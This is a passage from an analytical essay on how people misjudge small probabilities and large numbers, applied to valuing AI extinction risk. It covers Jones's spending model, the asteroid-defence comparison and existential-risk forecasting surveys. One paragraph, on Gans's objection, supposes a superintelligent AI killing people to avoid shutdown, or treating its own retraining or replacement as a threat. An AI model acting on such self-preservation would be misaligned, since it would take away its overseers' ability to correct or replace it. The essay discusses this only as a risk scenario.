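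The two errors would cancel at an elasticity of about 0.76, and above that she would worry too much. The bird survey is weak evidence about how people value human lives, so the illustration can't show whether most people are above or below 0.76. It does suggest that the response to the death toll matters more than the response to the probability, at least for people who have heard of the risk and haven't dismissed it.

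### Is the weighting a mistake?

Someone who gives a 1% chance of loss a weight of 4% might have failed to work out what the gamble is worth, in which case the remedy is to do the arithmetic. But she may simply hate having a small chance of disaster hanging over her, and be willing to pay extra to be rid of it. Following the arithmetic would then mean overriding something she cares about.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tried to separate the two by taking the risk out of the gambles. He showed people 100 imaginary boxes, of which 10, for example, held $25 and the rest held nothing. In one version, a computer would open a box at random and pay out its contents, making a lottery with a 10% chance of $25. The other version, which Oprea calls a mirror, paid the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $2.50 for certain. Whatever a person's attitude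 to risk, she should value the mirror at $2.50.

Oprea recruited 184 participants online for the main experiment. They overvalued the mirrors with few full boxes and undervalued the ones with many, just as they did with the lotteries. Across the tasks, the pattern was about 97% as strong without risk as with it. The people who strayed furthest from expected value in the mirrors also tended to stray furthest in the lotteries, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation fell to 0.62 when Oprea counted only how far each person erred in the usual direction. Only 14% of participants showed the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors. He concluded that much of what economists call probability weighting is a mistake people make when something is hard to value.

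Oprea also tried to make the arithmetic easier by using 4 boxes instead of 100 and, in some tasks, prizes of $20 instead of $25, but this hardly helped. He infers that people guessed to avoid the effort of setting the problem up, not because they were stuck on the multiplication. Students playing for five times the money did better, though the pattern still appeared in their lotteries and their mirrors.

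Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed his data in *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity Comment* and found that 75% of the participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions about the instructions. The other 25% mostly valued the mirrors at their expected value but still showed the usual weighting when valuing lotteries. On this reading, most participants never understood what a mirror was, and many may have taken it for another lottery.

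Uri Simonsohn, one of the critics, reported on the blog Data Colada that 21% of participants in Oprea's experiment gave incoherent valuations, such as paying more for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. He also explained how careless answers can look like probability weighting. The right value for 10% of $25 is $2.50, and nearly all the amounts on the list are higher, so a person who picks one at random will usually "overvalue" it. The right value for 90% of $25 is $22.50, and the same person will usually undervalue it. People who answer at random will do so in both tasks, which would also produce a correlation between the tasks.

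In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the critics got their result by switching from means to medians. Among people who made no errors, the mean valuation of a mirror still departs from its expected value in the usual direction, and valuations of mirrors and lotteries are still correlated. He also objects to discarding people's data over one early error, because the questions were meant to train them and they made far fewer errors by the end.

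The point about training is fair, but the defence by averages is weaker than it looks, because careless answers distort averages. An answer for a mirror worth $2.50 can be at most $2.50 too low but as much as $22.50 too high. Oprea notes that about 75% of the departures from expected value are in the usual direction. But in the mirrors with 10, 25, 75 or 90 full boxes, someone picking amounts at random between $0 and $25 would err in that direction 75% to 90% of the time.

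Later experiments have mostly gone against Oprea. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, ran several with more than 4,000 people and took care to make clear which tasks involved no risk. They studied two other patterns that economists have long seen in gambling choices, including people's reluctance to accept even small bets. Both largely persisted where there was risk and shrank sharply where there was none, once people understood the task. This is indirect evidence about probability weighting, and neither these experiments nor Oprea's, which used probabilities no lower than 10%, tested the tiny probabilities that matter for catastrophes.

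The economist Peter Wakker thinks the disagreement is partly about the word "preference". Oprea uses it only for what is truly good for a person, while most economists use it for whatever she chooses. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (Wakker, 2025), he points out that Kahneman and Tversky never presented probability weighting as rational. They expected it to have "normatively unacceptable consequences" and traced it to general habits of perception that also operate where there is no risk. Wakker therefore sees complexity as part of the explanation of the weighting, not a rival to it.

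Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber propose that people respond too little to changes in probability because of cognitive uncertainty, a person's doubt about whether she has found the best answer for herself. People who aren't sure what a chance is worth to them drift towards a middling answer, so they value a 1% chance too highly and a 99% chance too little. In their experiments, the people who felt least sure of their valuations also responded least to changes in the probability.

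If Enke and Graeber are right, people should be especially insensitive to the probability of an AI catastrophe, since hardly anyone feels sure what to make of it. But low confidence may not be a good sign that someone has made a mistake. Bernheim and colleagues found that people often report low confidence because they don't know how the gamble will turn out, or because they find the two options about equally good. In their risky tasks, less confident people responded more strongly to changes in the gamble, which is the opposite of what Enke and Graeber's account implies.

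In the 1992 experiment, the screen displayed each gamble's expected value, but the students still gave unlikely losses too much weight. They may have ignored the figure, or they may have looked at it and preferred something else, but either way a missing calculation was not the problem. This counts against the hope that arithmetic will correct the weighting.

A preference about one's own money also doesn't settle how a government should treat other people's lives. Suppose a government can afford one of two programmes, each aimed at a disaster that would kill 1,000 people. The first eliminates a 1% chance of disaster and saves 10 lives on average. The second cuts a 50% chance to 48% and saves 20. Under the 1992 weights, the first is worth about three times as much as the second, because people care so much about reducing a small chance to zero. An individual may be entitled to pay extra for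 that peace of mind, but an official who follows the same weights lets ten more people die on average and needs a better reason than intuition. This is a strong argument for using arithmetic in public decisions, and it holds even if Oprea is wrong.

### Millions and billions

Innumeracy about large numbers is easier to demonstrate, because each number has one correct position on a line. In 2013 David Landy, Noah Silbert and Aleah Goldin reported experiments in which American adults marked the positions of large numbers on a line from a thousand to a billion. A million belongs 0.1% of the way along, which is one millimetre from the left end of a metre-long line. About half of the participants placed the numbers roughly correctly, and nearly all the others put a million close to the middle.

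These participants placed a million in the middle of the line and spaced the numbers evenly within each half, which puts 500 million about 75% of the way along. They weren't using a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step multiplies the number by the same amount. That would also put a million at the exact middle, but 500 million would be at 95%. They seem to have treated "thousand, million, billion" as a list of equally spaced words. The people who did this also tended to be more optimistic about political measures that were too small to achieve much.

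Christina Boyce-Jacino and colleagues found in 2022 that people also had difficulty ranking public programmes by cost when the figures were in millions and billions, and paid too little attention to how many times larger one was than another. They did better when the researchers scaled the figures down, for instance to a cost per person. In a country of 330 million people, a programme costing $700 million comes to about $2 each and one costing $700 billion to about $2,100.

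The third premise of the argument for calculation, that people lose track of large numbers, is thus true of many people but not all. It also matters less for extinction than for smaller disasters, because people can understand "everyone" without a sense of how large 8 billion is. The confusion does more harm when they compare an AI disaster that kills 5 million people with one that kills 500 million, or consider whether $100 million is a lot to spend on preventing either.

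Restating a death toll per person, unlike restating a budget that way, replaces a large number with a small probability, which people also handle badly. For example, a disaster that kills 8 million people out of 8 billion gives each person a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in it. Giving the toll as a share of the population may be safer, because "one person in every thousand" has the same meaning and lets the reader picture one death in a town of a thousand.

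### Risks that add up over the years

Forecasts of catastrophe cover a set period, and small annual risks accumulate over a lifetime. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% every year, the chance of avoiding it is 0.999 for one year and 0.999^75, or about 0.928, for 75 years. The risk over the whole period is therefore about 7.2%. Adding up the annual risks gives 7.5%, which is close enough, but this shortcut fails for larger risks. At 5% a year, it gives 375% over 75 years, while the right answer is 98%.

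People tend to underestimate how quickly a small chance builds up over repeated tries. In an experiment Maya Bar-Hillel published in 1973, people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red, or on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries, with replacement, from a bag in which a tenth were red. Most preferred the first bet, although the second is slightly better, with a 52% chance of winning. Tversky and Kahneman later explained the error as anchoring, in which people start from the 10% chance on a single try and don't adjust far enough. The experiment shows the direction of the error but not its usual size, which must depend on the number of tries and how small the chance is on each one.

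Stating a risk over a longer period can change what people intend to do. In 1978 Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein told some people the risk of dying on a single car journey, about 1 in 3.5 million, and told others the risk over a lifetime of some 40,000 journeys, about 1%. Those given the lifetime figure were more inclined to wear a seat belt. Similarly, a 1% annual chance of a flood comes to 26% over a 30-year mortgage, though the annual figure sounds small enough to ignore.

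Both annual and lifetime figures for the risk of AI catastrophe can mislead. A reader who sees only "0.1% a year" may dismiss a risk that amounts to 7.2% over a 75-year life. But that calculation relies on the annual risk staying constant, and there is little reason to expect that when the technology is changing fast. The danger might be concentrated in a few years and then pass, or it might grow.

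People are very bad at estimating exponential growth intuitively. In 1975, William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue exponentially growing series of numbers, and found that it was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth beforehand nor everyday experience of it helped.

If the annual risk starts at 0.1% and doubles each year, it reaches 51% in the tenth year, and the risk over the decade is 72%. If the annual risk stays at 0.1%, the risk over the decade is 1%. A person who judges by feel will probably underestimate the 72% figure badly. Using a calculator avoids that error, but someone still has to choose the growth rate, and in this example that choice changes the answer by a factor of 72.

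## An economic model: the sum worked out for AI catastrophe

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates the value of reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. He starts from the roughly $10 million that US government agencies use as the value of a statistical life, so removing a 1% chance of death is worth 1% of that, or $100,000, to each person. American GDP per head is about $85,000 a year, so removing a risk that sounds small is worth more than everything the country produces in a year.

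The $100,000 is a single sum for the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years. If the danger is spread over the next two decades, that sum comes to $5,000 a year, or 5% to 6% of GDP. Jones counts only people alive today, so a reader can accept the result without any view about the long-term future.

Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit it, mostly by staying at home. He doesn't rely on the comparison, since nobody showed that 4% was the right amount.

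### From the value of a life to a share of GDP

The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk, but money may remove only part of it. Jones therefore asks how much a person should spend on safety if she wants the last dollar spent on it to do her as much good as the last dollar she spends on herself. The answer is

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income spent on safety. Effectiveness is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

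Jones uses figures he regards as low: 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life. Multiplying them implies that spending should be about 1.8% of GDP. An effectiveness of 0.01 means that 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. Jones offers no evidence for this modest-sounding figure except that it seems plausible. In his January 2025 draft, he called spending at least 1.8% "likely optimal", and by March he had changed this to "could be optimal".

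The formula also doesn't show whether to start spending. A 1% increase from zero is still zero, so at zero spending the elasticity is zero and both sides of the equation are zero. To answer that question, Jones needs a curve that relates the risk to the amount spent.

### The full model

The curve he chose is

risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−ax)

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and x is the share of GDP spent each year. The constant a depends on how well the spending works. Jones sets it by asking what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a whole year's GDP on the problem. His baseline answer is half. With ten years until the danger arrives, a is −10 × ln(0.5), or 6.93.

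At baseline δ₀ is 1% and φ is also a half, so spending 10% of GDP for ten years, which adds up to one year's GDP, lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. No amount of money gets it below 0.5%. Jones then finds the level of spending at which the last dollar does equal good in safety and in consumption:

| Inputs | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
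| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Since every input is uncertain, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random. The average result was 8.1% of GDP a year. About 65% of the runs gave at least 1%, and 33% gave zero.

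Jones chose the input ranges himself, and running the model 10 million times doesn't make them more accurate. He drew the initial risk evenly from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, the effectiveness of a year's GDP from 0% to 99% and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million. He calls the range for the risk relatively conservative, because the median answer in a survey of AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. When he raised the top of that range to 10%, average spending rose to 20.7% of GDP.

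The shape of the distribution matters as much as its upper end. When the risk is drawn evenly from 0% to 2%, only about one draw in 200 falls below 1 in 10,000. Someone with no idea of the order of magnitude might instead give equal weight to each tenfold step between 1 in a million and 2%. With the other inputs at baseline, 79% of these draws would give zero spending, compared with 12% of Jones's.

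In a 2024 paper, which he summarised in slides the following year, Jones also asked what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth of 10% a year. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income is assumed to lose its value, an assumption most readers would never notice. It is 33% on one standard assumption and 2% or less on others that are just as standard. If AI also halved ordinary death rates, the acceptable risk would be about 25% even on the more cautious assumptions.

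### Where the recommended spending falls to zero

The first dollar is worth spending only if it buys more than a dollar's worth of safety. In the model this condition is

a × φ × δ₀ × value of life > 1

The value of life here is about 120 years of consumption. Jones reduces it from 180 because a 40-year-old will have 30 years left, not 40, when the danger arrives, and because he discounts the future by 1% a year. With *a* = 6.93 and φ = 0.5, the left side is about 416 times the risk, so it equals 1 when the risk is 0.24%. Below that risk, it is best to spend nothing. Jones often replaces 6.93 with 5, a linear approximation that simplifies the algebra, which raises the threshold to 0.33%.

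At a risk of 1%, then, the country should spend 15.8% of its GDP every year, and at 0.1% it should spend nothing. Solving the equation for risks between those points gives a best spending level of 0.6% of GDP at a risk of 0.25% and 2.7% at 0.3%. In a $29 trillion economy, that 0.05-percentage-point increase in risk raises the best spending level by about $600 billion a year.

This is good evidence that people should calculate. Both 1% and 0.1% feel small, and people wouldn't guess from that feeling alone that a threshold lies between them.

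But it is even better evidence for the reply, because someone has to choose between 1% and 0.1% before the model is useful. If people can't feel the difference between the two, it's hard to see how they could judge which is right.

### Ten years of spending and one year's cost

Jones calls his results stunning. On the weak version of the argument for calculation, a result that clashes so badly with intuition is a reason to look for the cause, and here the cause appears to be an error in the model.

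Applying his opening sum to his final answer shows this most easily. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000 and lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, or by a third of a percentage point. If a full percentage point is worth $100,000, a third of one is worth $33,000, so people would pay about four times what the reduction is worth. The ratio is worse if money can remove only 20% of the risk, because each person would then pay $50,000 for a reduction worth $7,000.

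The mismatch seems to be in the units. The constant a counts the effect of ten years of spending, but Jones compares the value of life, measured in years of consumption, with the cost of only one year's spending. His opening sum avoids this by dividing the $100,000 by the number of years. The published percentages would make sense if the country spent the money only once and a tenth of a year's GDP were enough to halve the removable risk, but Jones says that would take a whole year's GDP.

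Counting the cost of all ten years of spending raises the risk threshold tenfold, to about 2.4%. At Jones's baseline risk of 1%, the best spending is then zero, because even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The best spending reaches 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 5%, rather than at 0.5%, and 15.8% at a risk of 10%. By a rough calculation, it would also be zero in most of the 10 million runs.

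The August slides kept the same parameters and results. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school in January, still reported an average of just over 8% of GDP, along with Jones's view that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

That view may well still hold after the correction. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a *New York Times* article, cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024. At $10 million a life, another $100 million pays for itself if it prevents ten expected deaths. A 0.1% risk of extinction means 340,000 expected deaths in the United States alone, so the money would need to remove only 1/34,000 of the risk, or 1/340,000 if the risk is 1%.

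This spending would still not be worthwhile under the model, because its curve assumes that each dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk. The first $100 million therefore works hardly better than the thousandth. In practice, people usually start with the cheapest and most useful measures. If that is true of AI safety, some spending is worthwhile even at risks far below the threshold, though this is little help in deciding whether the right amount is $1 billion or $1 trillion. Jones ended his slides with a much smaller proposal than his model's: $100 billion a year, or a third of 1% of GDP. That would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk to Americans by 3 in 100,000, but on his baseline curve it would lower it by about 1 in 100,000.

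Readers can find the mistake, like Posner's division error, only because the author published his arithmetic. They would never have found it by arguing about whether the risk is 1% or 5%.

### What asteroid spending implies

Judith Chevalier, the economist who discussed Jones's paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, accepted his conclusion that society should be investing significantly (*Existential AI risk*, 2025). But she doubted whether people value their lives at $10 million each when everyone might die at once. Agencies take that figure from risks such as car and aeroplane accidents, which kill a few people at a time.

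She looked at what the United States spends on asteroid defence and ran Posner's method the other way, starting from the probability to work out the implied value of a life:

1. An asteroid that might end civilisation has a chance of about 1 in 700,000 a year. One that could destroy a city has a chance of about 1 in 20,000, and a 2% chance of landing on the United States if it comes. Together these give a risk of about 2.4 in a million a year to the country or a substantial part of it.
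2. NASA's work since 2015, which included knocking a harmless asteroid off course in 2022, may have halved the risk. Over ten years that is a reduction of 12 in a million.
3. In a population of 340 million, it saves about 4,100 lives on average.
4. The work cost at most $3 billion. Dividing by 4,100 gives roughly $0.75 million a life.

Jones's comparable figure is $7.5 million, which is his $10 million adjusted for ten years of ageing. Chevalier estimates that Europe underspends to a similar degree. If foreigners' lives count as well, the American figure looks lower still. If we treat the end of civilisation as the death of all 8 billion people, the halving would save some 57,000 lives from the largest asteroids at about $52,000 each, almost exactly the value Posner chose for risks of this kind.

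Her sum has the same weakness as the ones she criticises. The halving is a guess, as she says. If NASA had removed 5% of the risk instead of 50%, the implied value of a life would be about $7.5 million and there would be nothing to explain. She also has to assume that each extra dollar saves as many lives as the one before. Otherwise $0.75 million is only what it cost to save each life, and people often pay less for a thing than it is worth to them.

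Chevalier offers two possible explanations if spending really is too low. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Or they may care a great deal but be unable to judge very small probabilities accurately, and so never press the government to do more. If the first explanation is right, $10 million is the wrong value to use for extinction, at least for a government that wants to follow its citizens' preferences. If the second is right, $10 million is the right value, and low spending is a mistake that a calculation can correct.

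She cites a 2023 Pew Research Center poll in which 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it. This seems to favour the second reading. But people readily call a risk a top priority when they aren't asked to rank it against other things, as Coleman and colleagues found with extinction in general.

An experiment could separate the readings by varying the probability and the kind of disaster independently. Researchers might describe a programme that removes a 1 in 700,000 annual risk of death from every person in the country. They would tell one group that the risk is of everybody dying together, and another that the same average number would die in unconnected accidents. If people misjudge small probabilities, both groups should offer too little for the programme, but if they undervalue preventing extinction itself,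 only the first group should. A second pair of groups could consider a 10% risk, where poor calibration should matter much less but undervaluing the prevention of extinction would still lower the first group's offers.

No study has done exactly this. In experiments by Coleman and colleagues, people who first thought about the loss of a city named a much lower probability at which extinction should take priority. A settled view of how bad extinction is shouldn't change so easily, so the result is weak evidence that people have trouble with the numbers.

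Low spending may also result from free riding rather than psychology. If one country deflects an asteroid, every other country benefits without paying. Chevalier expects this problem to be worse for AI, because a country that holds back its own AI industry gives up income while others may speed up. Covid is a poor comparison in this respect, because the people who stayed at home mostly protected themselves.

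### Whether there is a risk to reduce

The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Jones present the paper, objected to the probability. As he understood the argument, a superintelligent AI would kill people because it feared they would shut it down. He replied that people are refusing to slow AI development because AI is so valuable to them, and that nobody threatens something so valuable. He argued that an AI would have reason to attack only once it was no longer economically useful.

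If Gans is right, δ₀ should be lower. In the published model, lowering it from 1% to 0.25%, for example, reduces optimal spending from 15.8% of GDP to 0.6%.

Gans's argument covers only one route to extinction, though. Jones also has in mind people who use AI to design a lethal virus, and that danger doesn't depend on whether the AI is under threat. Gans agrees that malicious users are a serious danger and thinks they deserve more attention. The value of AI in general also doesn't protect any particular system. A company that earns billions from AI may still retrain or replace its current model, and if the model had goals of its own, that might be enough of a threat. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence (2025)* objects more broadly that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, and more careful multiplication can't answer that objection.

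### Models from 2026

Later models mostly examine who would pay for safety rather than how much to spend on it. Jones's model has a single representative person who pays for safety and gets all the benefit. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study competing firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the market is large enough, the firms race even though they expect winning to leave them worse off. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race? (2026)* models rival states in a similar way to find how bad a catastrophe would have to be before pausing is in each state's own interest. It uses a risk of 15%, taken from expert surveys, where Jones used 1%. Both papers cite experts, and the choice between their figures would be enough to reverse the recommendation from Jones's corrected model.

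In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) assumes that a regulator has already decided how much service an AI company's customers can be made to give up for safety, and asks how to get the most safety for it. The answer to this question depends less on the probability of catastrophe. The computing power for extra safety research can come from customers or from research on more capable models. In his main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if development goes ahead at full speed, a figure based on the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Taking computing power from customers, and using more of it early, lowers this to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, the same policy lowers it to 14%, and the point at which slowing capability research becomes the more efficient option doesn't change.

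People who disagree about the size of the risk could therefore agree on how to use a given budget, although they would still disagree about how big it should be. They would also need to know how much protection safety research provides, which Jones's model represents as effectiveness. Gan (2026) points out in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, that nobody has measured this.

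Gan considers a case where a regulator promises both to cap the monthly risk and to delay development by no more than a year. The most advanced model would start out 57 times too dangerous, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. With every chip devoted to safety, each halving would take about three months on his assumptions, so the work would take about 17 of the 30 months the regulator has. If safety research were only slightly more than half as productive as he assumes, it would take almost all 30 months, even with no computing power left to build the model.

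## Expert and public surveys: where the probability of catastrophe comes from

In Jones's model, the optimal spending on AI safety can be a large share of GDP or nothing, depending on the assumed probability of extinction. Modellers get that probability through elicitation, which is any procedure for getting people to state a belief as a number. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, has the most striking evidence of how much the procedure matters.

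### 1 in 20 or 1 in 15 million

Alongside a forecasting tournament in 2022, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates online, asking them for the percentage probability that humanity would go extinct by 2100. It then asked people from the same sample again in a different format. It showed them the odds of ten events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn growing up to be president of the United States (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1 in X chance".

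| Median answer, by 2100 | As a percentage | As odds, with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

A 5% chance comes to 400 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance comes to about 530, roughly the toll of two large airliner crashes. The graduates had learned nothing new about AI, pandemics or nuclear war between the two versions.

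The new version changed both the answer format and the examples on the screen, so the result can't show which change mattered. An experiment with four groups could separate them. Two groups would give percentages and two would give odds, and one group in each pair would see the examples. If the format is responsible, both odds groups should give low answers.

The examples probably influenced people's answers. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director described a further test. His team removed the rarest examples from the list, and several people then chose the lowest probability left. Karger wasn't sure how to interpret this. These people may be bad at judging small probabilities, or they may have wanted to say "very unlikely" and picked the lowest number listed to express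 that.

If these respondents meant "very unlikely", their answers express a rank rather than a probability, and the resulting number depended on the survey's list of examples. Someone who answers 2% on the percentage form may also mean only "very unlikely", since 1% and 2% are about the smallest percentages most people ever use. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When asked on a *New York Times* podcast for her probability that AI would cause human extinction, she said that she had to be an optimist, and then gave a figure of about 15%.

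### Why percentages come out high

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes the drop to anchoring and thinks it could work in both directions. Percentages bring to mind the range from 1 to 99, because people mostly see them in election forecasts and exam results, while "1 in" brings to mind lotteries. Very small percentages are also awkward to enter, since anyone who believes 1 in 15 million has to type 0.0000067 into a percentage box that seems meant for whole numbers.

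Errors near the end of a scale cause a different problem because they can be much larger in one direction than the other, as with the cheapest mirrors in Oprea's experiment. Suppose 95 of 100 people believe the risk is 1 in a million, and the other five misread the question and pick a random percentage between 0 and 100. The group's average will be about 2.5%, and it would be about the same if the 95 believed the risk was 1 in a billion.

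Researchers usually report medians because a few careless answers hardly change them. But a median doesn't correct an error that most people share, such as the one titotal calls humility bias. He imagines a friend, Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes and has to estimate the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Ed feels it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything on a subject he knows so little about, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high.

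The "Heisenberg effect", in which asking people about a rare event makes them overweight it, could have raised the graduates' answers on both forms. It can't explain the gap between the forms, since both included a question about extinction.

These results don't show that 1 in 15 million is the right answer. Odds have no lower limit, so a person can be wrong by any factor in either direction. The list of examples also pulled people towards tiny numbers, just as the percentage box pulled them towards large ones. At least one of the two medians is wrong by a factor of hundreds, and both may be. College graduates also have no special knowledge of what could kill everyone.

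### Experts and superforecasters

The tournament was supposed to do better by using people with relevant knowledge or skill. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or related subjects. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Participants first forecast alone and then argued in teams, and the institute paid prizes for explanations that teammates found useful.

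According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. On extinction caused by AI, the final medians were as follows:

| Extinction caused by AI by | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

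Under Jones's model, spending should be zero when the probability of catastrophe is below a threshold, which is 0.24% as published and 2.4% as corrected. The experts' 3% for 2100 is above both figures, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is between them. But Jones assumes that the danger arrives in ten years. The closest match to that horizon is 2030, and both groups' forecasts for 2030 are far below even 0.24%. An analyst could therefore use the experts' forecasts to argue for spending a great deal or nothing, depending on the year chosen. There is a case for the longer horizon, because safety work done this decade may still protect people in 2060.

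The public's 2% for AI lies between the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the experts' median of 3% for 2100. Karger said he had at first wondered whether he could have just asked random people on the internet. The resemblance looked more worrying after the follow-up, because if people who say 2% will say 1 in 30 million on another form, perhaps the experts' and superforecasters' answers would move as well. When Karger gave the interview, nobody had tried the odds form on either group. Their answers would probably move less, since many experts had settled views and superforecasters handle probabilities all the time. But even a hundredfold drop, much smaller than the public's, would take the experts from 3% to 0.03%.

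The experts had also seen other people's numbers. The tournament's briefing on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%, so a forecaster with no firm view would probably have seen 5% as the respectable answer. The medians may also hide disagreement. As titotal notes, AI experts' estimates for the next few years alone ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 billion.

### Months of argument

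If AI experts and superforecasters had disagreed because each group lacked facts the other had, discussion should have brought their forecasts together. In the first, private round, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 6% among the experts and 0.5% among the superforecasters. By the end, these had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap had roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger gives this convergence little weight because other things happened during those months, including news about AI.

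Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions whose answers could not embarrass them for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

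Some of the arguments were poor. Karger recalls an expert who based his forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster who replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. It is also unclear whom the experts represented. Readers commenting on the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in the effective altruism movement regard extinction from AI as a leading problem. They may have joined because they had studied the risk, or joining may have persuaded them of it.

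Forecasters usually try harder when they are paid for accuracy, but a prize for correctly predicting extinction could never be paid, and 2100 is too far off to wait to pay for other forecasts. The institute instead rewarded forecasters for predicting what the others would say. This gave them a reason to think carefully, but it also rewarded knowing the group's opinion, whether or not that opinion was right. The forecasters who best predicted the others' answers gave lower estimates of every kind of catastrophe.

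The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed even more. The group worried about AI put the risk by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject and came to understand one another's arguments well, but their estimates hardly converged. The institute also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups' estimates closer, and the best one it found would close the gap by only about one percentage point on average.

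The worried group and the sceptics gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 40% and 30% respectively. Such outcomes included extinction and the death of half of humanity. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. A person could be a sceptic because of her forecast for 2100 and still think the danger large enough to justify a great deal of safety work, provided there will be time to do it later.

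### What the short-run forecasts show

By September 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what AI systems actually went on to achieve:

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
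|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Experts and superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Over all 38 questions, however, which included hydrogen prices and carbon capture, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a forecaster's accuracy had almost no correlation with her views on long-term risk. The experts' smaller error on progress is therefore little reason to think they are also closer to the truth about extinction. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that continued the current trend.

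The superforecasters' mistake about progress ought to raise their estimate of the risk somewhat. When the institute asked them to suppose that very powerful AI would arrive by 2070, their median probability of AI extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, still a third of the experts' figure. Most of the remaining disagreement must be about what such systems would do and whether people could stop them, and a score on a mathematics test is weak evidence about either.

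Short-run scores are an even weaker check on small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of a series of unlikely events, when the true chance of each is 1 in 10,000. After 38 questions, probably none of the events will have happened, but that would also be the most likely result if 1% were right. About 300 questions would have to pass without a single event before 1% began to look doubtful, and about 3,000 before 0.1% did. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on such forecasts comes slowly and that good short-run proxies for them are hard to find.

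### Surveys of AI researchers

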